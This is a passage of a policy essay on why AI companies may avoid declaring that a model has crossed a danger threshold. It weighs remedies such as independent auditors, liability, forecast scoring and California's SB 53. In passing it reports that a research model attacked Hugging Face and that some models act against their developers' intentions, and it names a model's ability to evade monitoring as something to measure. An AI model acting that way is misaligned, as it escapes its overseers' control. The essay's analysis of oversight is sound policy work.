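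An AI company also has much better access to evidence than a famine analyst does, since nobody can keep it away from its own model. Outsiders, like the surveyors at the edge of North Gaza, lack that access. They may suspect that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but the company controls the data and has the most to lose from a declaration. Local doctors, aid workers and journalists can see Ebola patients and hungry children for themselves and contradict an official account, as Médecins Sans Frontières did in 2014 when it warned that Ebola was out of control. A dangerous ability in an unreleased model may be visible only to the company's staff and the few evaluators it admits.

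Lowering the level is also harder for AI. A harvest or a ceasefire can end a famine, and the police can arrest a bomber's accomplices, but a model that can break into well-protected systems will keep that ability as long as anyone has a working copy. The danger may still fall as safeguards improve or defenders repair the flaws the model exploits, but a company can't report that drop on a scale that measures only capability.

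## Designs that keep a threshold credible

An institution with K = 12, F = 2 and M = 10 never declares, because it would need a probability of danger above (12 + 2)/(10 + 2), or about 117%. Forgiving all its false alarms (F = 0) wouldn't help, since the required probability would still be 12/10, or 120%. Whoever designs its threshold has to lower K, raise M or give the decision to someone else.

### Smaller steps and larger liabilities

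Suppose the K of 12 comes from a single threshold that triggers a halt. A designer could replace it with four thresholds that each add about 3. The first might require closer monitoring, the next two stronger security and limits on who can use the model, and only the last a halt. A new law might also raise M to 30 by making the institution pay for more of the harm it fails to prevent. The required probability is then (3 + 2)/(30 + 2), or about 16%.

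| Design | K | F | M | Declares if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, little liability | 12 | 2 | 10 | Never |
| Steps only | 3 | 2 | 10 | 42% |
| Liability only | 12 | 2 | 30 | 44% |
| Steps and liability | 3 | 2 | 30 | 16% |

Even with both changes, the institution would stay silent about a danger it considered 10% likely, although society's cut-off is 5%. Steps also work less well if the institution looks ahead. If each declaration has a 50% chance of leading to the next, the institution's expected loss from the first one is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375, or about 5.6, and its cut-off rises to 24%.

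There is little direct evidence that steps make institutions more honest. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical after taking on most of the burden, and Anthropic declared its research threshold met after dropping the automatic pause. Both cases fit the idea, but other things had changed too. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have US government agencies set a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards at each level. It bases this scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A laboratory can move to a higher biosafety level without admitting fault, and a company might declare a threshold crossed more readily if moving to a higher AI level were equally routine.

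If declarations became routine, they would alarm people less when there was reason for alarm. A company could also promptly take the steps that require little of it, then argue for years that it was just below the one that requires much more.

Liability has to attach to the harm, not to the declaration. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Such liability raises M. A law that punished companies only for dangers they knew about could have the opposite effect, because a declaration would prove that they knew. If the legal risk of declaring added 6 to K, the 16% in the example would become 34%. Liability also stops working for the largest disasters, since a bankrupt company can't pay, and it may discourage useful products along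 with dangerous ones.

### A declarer with nothing to lose

An independent declarer can decide without bearing K. The experts who confirm famines can do this, but some of the best evidence comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes how these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

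The researchers then ran a two-year experiment. They assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Checking an AI evaluation is also harder than remeasuring a chimney, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about what a model can do.

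Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must also form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and faces no penalty for missing the date. The agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

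Under this agreement, each company hires its own auditor, much as the factories did before the experiment. The company would still make any declaration that a threshold had been crossed. Its auditor could contradict it, but the public would find out only if the auditor were free to publish.

Anthropic has proposed a stronger version in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which recommends that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that the evaluator should have no financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient one.

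The company's confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained and reported on in October, is less strict about money. It would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). But if a company can choose a different evaluator next year, this year's results still affect the evaluator's income. The assignment system would solve that problem, so it matters more than the payment rule.

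Independent evaluators can do little without access. METR's reviews of Anthropic were unusually thorough, yet the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside companies with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators can see results as they arrive, before anyone has drafted a reassuring report. But they may come to think like the staff around them, or hope to join them. The pool of experts is small. By the time Carnegie published its November 2026 review of California's AI law, one of the writers had moved to Anthropic and one of the advisers to OpenAI. Such moves are normal and don't suggest that anybody's work was biased, but an evaluator who might later want a job at a company has a reason not to embarrass it.

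Letting the evaluator publish a short verdict that the company can't edit would reduce the problem of redaction. The verdict could be one of three: crossed, not crossed or unclear. The evidence could stay secret, but outsiders would then have to trust the evaluator, who may also be biased. For example, an evaluator who would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay has a reason to declare a threshold crossed too readily.

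### Who has to prove what

The "cannot rule out" standard lets a company act on a danger without first announcing that the danger exists. It has worked at least twice, with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and Astra in 2026.

The standard inevitably restricts many harmless models. Of the models that are exactly 5% likely to be dangerous, 19 in 20 are harmless. With the figures used earlier for society (K = 2, F = 3 and M = 100), declaring all 20 dangerous would cause a loss of 20 × 2 + 19 × 3 = 97, slightly less than the loss of 100 from missing the one dangerous model. A company that bears most of the 97 and little of the 100 will want to prove that each model is safe.

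A company could avoid declaring a threshold crossed by repeating tests until the model looks safe. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one test, and the tests are independent, the chance that it looks safe on at least one of five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The company could avoid suspicion of this by naming the tests and passing scores in advance, but Anthropic gave up that approach because tests chosen in advance may miss new risks. Publishing the results of every test it ran would leave the company freer to change its tests and would still expose selective reporting.

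A time limit would address the other weakness, that a company can leave the question open indefinitely. After six months, say, the company would have to show that the model was below the threshold or publicly treat it as having crossed. The deadline would sometimes force a company to declare a threshold crossed on weak evidence, but this drawback is smaller when the safeguards are already in place and the declaration adds little to them.

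### Levels that can come down

Declaring a threshold crossed is less risky if the institution can reverse the declaration. In the earlier example, where an institution thought a danger 90% likely, the expected loss was 8.2 from declaring at once and 7.2 + 1.8r from waiting for a test, where r is the chance that a real danger would do its harm before the test was done. The institution therefore waited if r was below about 56%. Suppose it can now lift its safeguards when a test clears the model, and so recover 6 of the 8 units it lost by declaring. There is a 10% chance that the danger isn't real, so the expected loss from declaring at once falls to 8.2 − 0.1 × 6 = 7.6, and waiting is better only if r is below about 22%.

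The records of the British and American terrorism alerts suggest that officials use a high level more freely when they can lower it, and that an expiry date prevents them from leaving it in place through inertia alone. But an AI model doesn't lose a dangerous ability when an alert expires. An AI company would need to report what the model can do separately from how much risk remains with the current safeguards. It would revise the capability finding only if the original was wrong, but could raise or lower the risk estimate.

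If safeguards lapse automatically on the expiry date, a company can get rid of them by letting a review run late. It is safer to keep them in place until the company publishes a case for removing them, but this makes the original declaration more expensive and so loses part of the benefit of having an expiry date.

### A scale without a top

The Doomsday Clock has little room left before midnight, and OpenAI has already used its highest cybersecurity level. Earthquake magnitudes have no official maximum, so seismologists never have to decide whether to save the top number for a worse earthquake. An open-ended measure of AI capability would have the same advantage.

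An open-ended scale would make it easier to avoid a declaration, because a company could publish higher and higher numbers without ever calling one dangerous, so the scale would still need thresholds. Probabilities express danger more directly, and an experiment with winter road managers suggests that people make better decisions when they see them. But if a rule takes effect at a probability of 5%, a company has a reason to report 4%, and nobody can disprove a single estimate of 4%.

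In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an open-ended measure for AI companies to share. It uses a language model's perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity (about 2.1 in this case), so each can be calculated from the other, and lower values of both mean better prediction.

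Pachocki suggested that each company adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI also published its own figures. Pachocki acknowledged that this told competitors more about where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for publishing them anyway and thought perplexity was a good candidate for one measure among several.

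On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, broadened the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards before a company passes each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they didn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, since a limit that moves only when safeguards improve would still restrain a company with poor safeguards. But if the company judges its own safeguards, it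 can move the limit whenever it likes.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

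Kaplan also thinks a company could easily cheat by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. He expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

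An independent estimate supports his first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the capability of downloadable models at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as that of the best downloadable models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so two years under an unchanged cap would still bring at least about a year's normal improvement. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already pointed out that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that progress came mainly from larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods.

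Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would be harder to cheat because a company would have to disguise several results consistently. But Anthropic has struggled since 2025 to define the speed of research, and a company could argue about which measure should prevail when the measures conflict. Several imperfect measures would work better if crossing the threshold on any one led to an outside review, and only the reviewer could declare a false alarm.

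Under either company's proposal, each company would declare its own crossings. An outsider could contradict a declaration only with access to the model and the test. Perplexity at least makes this possible in principle, since anyone with the pretrained model can measure it on the same text. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, including Pachocki, Kaplan and Amodei, warns that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure also gives companies a reason to prefer whichever measure would stop a rival first.

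### Scores for past warnings

A company that says its model is "approaching" a threshold can hardly be wrong. If it published a probability that an outside reviewer would find the threshold crossed within six months, people could check its record. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

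Lower scores are better, and a company gets its lowest expected score by stating the probability it believes. If it believes the probability is q but states p, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The company controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q.

Suppose a company estimates the probability of each of ten threshold crossings, and three happen. If it said 5% every time, its Brier score is 0.27, where lower is better. If it said 30% every time, it scores 0.21. If it said 70% for the three that happened and 10% for the rest, it scores 0.03. Each 5% estimate might have sounded responsible, but the record would show that the company had been too reassuring.

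Weather forecasters can learn from thousands of forecasts, while an AI company may cross only a few thresholds a year. Its forecasting scores would be very noisy unless it also predicted smaller things before it finished training a model, such as how the model will do on each dangerous-capability test. A company could improve its record by choosing easy questions or by influencing the answers, for example by withholding evidence from the reviewer. A fixed list of questions and an independent judge of the outcomes would make both harder. Forecasting takes little staff time, so the main drawbacks are embarrassment and whatever the forecasts reveal to competitors.

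### A log of every change

A public log of changes makes it harder to move a threshold quietly. Anthropic publishes a dated changelog for its RSP. Without it, outsiders could not easily have compared the policy's four wordings of the research threshold. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety framework within 30 days, with a justification.

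Neither requires a company to disclose the most useful fact, which is whether its newest model would have crossed the threshold as previously worded. A company could report its results under both wordings for six months after each change. If the results agreed, the revision would look harmless, but if the model crossed only the old threshold, readers would know to examine the reasons for the revision carefully. The company could still alter the outcome by changing its tests or its interpretation without changing the text, so the log should cover those changes too.

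A log of revisions is probably the easiest of the designs to adopt. It would make it easier to see when a company avoids a declaration by revising its threshold, but it wouldn't reduce K or make the company more willing to declare. It could also discourage good revisions if critics treated every change as an evasion. Some of Anthropic's revisions made its threshold easier to cross, and a log would help the company prove it.

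### Staff who disagree

Employees often know about a crossing before any outsider does. Protecting those who report it makes silence riskier for the institution. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an employee will reveal that the institution ignored its own criteria, and that it would lose 20 units as a result. Silence then adds 8 units to its expected loss, whether or not the danger is real. For the institution with K = 12, F = 2 and M = 10, declaring is better when 12 + 2(1 − p) < 10p + 8. It now declares if p is above 50%, whereas before it never did.

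SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law. An engineer on another team who notices a dangerous result may have less protection. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* welcomed the attention to whistleblowing in the policy recommendations that preceded the law, but criticised them for falling short of international best practice.

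A company can legally weaken the effect by telling fewer people. Anthropic's decision to share its unredacted Risk Reports less widely among its staff may be good security, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice a discrepancy. Reporting is also risky, because an employee may misunderstand the evidence or disclose details that help an attacker. A government office with security-cleared technical staff would be safer to report to than a newspaper. The law would also have to explicitly allow employees to report a disputed threshold. Otherwise, an employee who thinks the company should have declared a threshold crossed must first persuade a lawyer that its silence was illegal or seriously dangerous.

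### California's law

SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risks and to report certain safety incidents (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They must also follow the frameworks they publish. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can evaluate and the state can enforce.

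The company writes the thresholds and declares when one has been crossed. The state's Attorney General can challenge it in court if it breaks its framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the full requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. One violation therefore costs less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, which raises M very little. The law may also reward vague thresholds over precise ones, because a company can usually defend its own reading of ambiguous wording. OpenAI defended its reading when critics accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards.

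In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that nobody systematically checks compliance with the California law. It expects the state to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Carnegie's November 2026 review, *Trust but Verify*, is more favourable. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that governments that act too early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by letting companies design their own precautions, requiring them to disclose evidence, and giving government bodies a role in verifying it. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced the law.

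The two assessments differ less than they seem to. Singer and colleagues call the law a first step, and say California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. So far the state has made more progress on disclosure than on verification. Disclosure still helps detect under-declaration, because outsiders can compare a company's behaviour only with criteria it has published.

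### Three bills in Congress

Federal bills would give outsiders more power. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three serious proposals, none of which had become law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

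The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which combined independent audits and incident reports with requirements that grew with the size of the developer. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Size-based requirements determine which companies face the rules, but they don't make it easier for a large company to declare a threshold crossed.

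Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This reverses the usual burden, because a company that says nothing can't release its model. Like FRONTIER, the act relies on independent organisations to verify the company's claims, so the credibility of those checks would depend heavily on who chooses and pays the organisations. A company could also postpone a release decision by using its strongest model only internally, as OpenAI did with the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

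The SAFE AI Act would cover that case, because it would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The bill would also let a government body require companies to specify and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow. Regulators would then need to measure that growth, and would face the same problems that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing.

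The SAFE AI Act would make emergency orders to halt available almost immediately, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI progress has doubled in speed, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to.

Anthropic's draft bill would give the government much less discretion. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Requiring the risk to be imminent creates the same difficulty as a famine threshold that investigators can confirm only after many people have died, because a danger may become provable only when little time is left to prevent it. But the requirement would also protect companies from having useful models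 blocked on speculation.

| Rule or proposal | Who would declare | Who could contradict |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company | The Attorney General, protected employees and outside readers |
| White House auditor agreement | The company | An auditor the company hires |
| FRONTIER Act | The company, with independent verification | Verification organisations and the regulator |
| MONITOR Act | The regulator, by refusing approval | The company and verification organisations |
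| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | The company |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The company, or an evaluator that finds an imminent danger | Evaluators and, in extreme cases, the government |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Each company | Nobody specified |

In September 2026 a coalition of campaign groups urged the Senate to give government, not companies, the power to set binding standards. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), also called for mandatory independent audits, arguing that companies limit what voluntary transparency reveals. Having a government declare a threshold crossed would take the decision away from those who lose most by making it, but the decision could still be biased, since a minister may want to protect a national champion or look tough on AI before an election. SAFE and MONITOR would therefore work better if evaluators could publish their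 findings even when the government disagreed, as the famine experts do.

### When a trigger gives the wrong answer

Most of these designs make it harder for a company to use its judgement, and sometimes that judgement would have been right. A rule that halted development at a given test score, for example, would have relied on Astra's perfect result on a public test that OpenAI suspected was contaminated. A rule could also fail to trigger when it should. OpenAI's own criteria, read literally, might have kept Astra below Critical. Karnofsky objects to promising a pause years in advance on the grounds that nobody can foresee the evidence or the politics.

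A designer could require the declaration but keep the consequence flexible. The company or an evaluator would have to announce that a model met the published criteria, whatever anyone thought should happen next. A named official could then waive the usual consequence, but only in writing, with public reasons and for a limited time. This rule would have helped in 2019, when WHO's committee declined to recommend declaring the Ebola outbreak an emergency, partly because it thought a declaration would do no good. The committee would have had to decide first whether the outbreak met the definition, and argue separately about the response.

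Waivers could become routine, particularly if every company asked for one whenever a rival got ahead. The reasons would at least be on record, and a regulator could limit how many times an official renewed a waiver. A strict declaration rule would also put more pressure on whoever runs the tests, because a result just below the threshold would be the only way left to avoid an announcement. Independent testers would therefore be more necessary than under a flexible rule.
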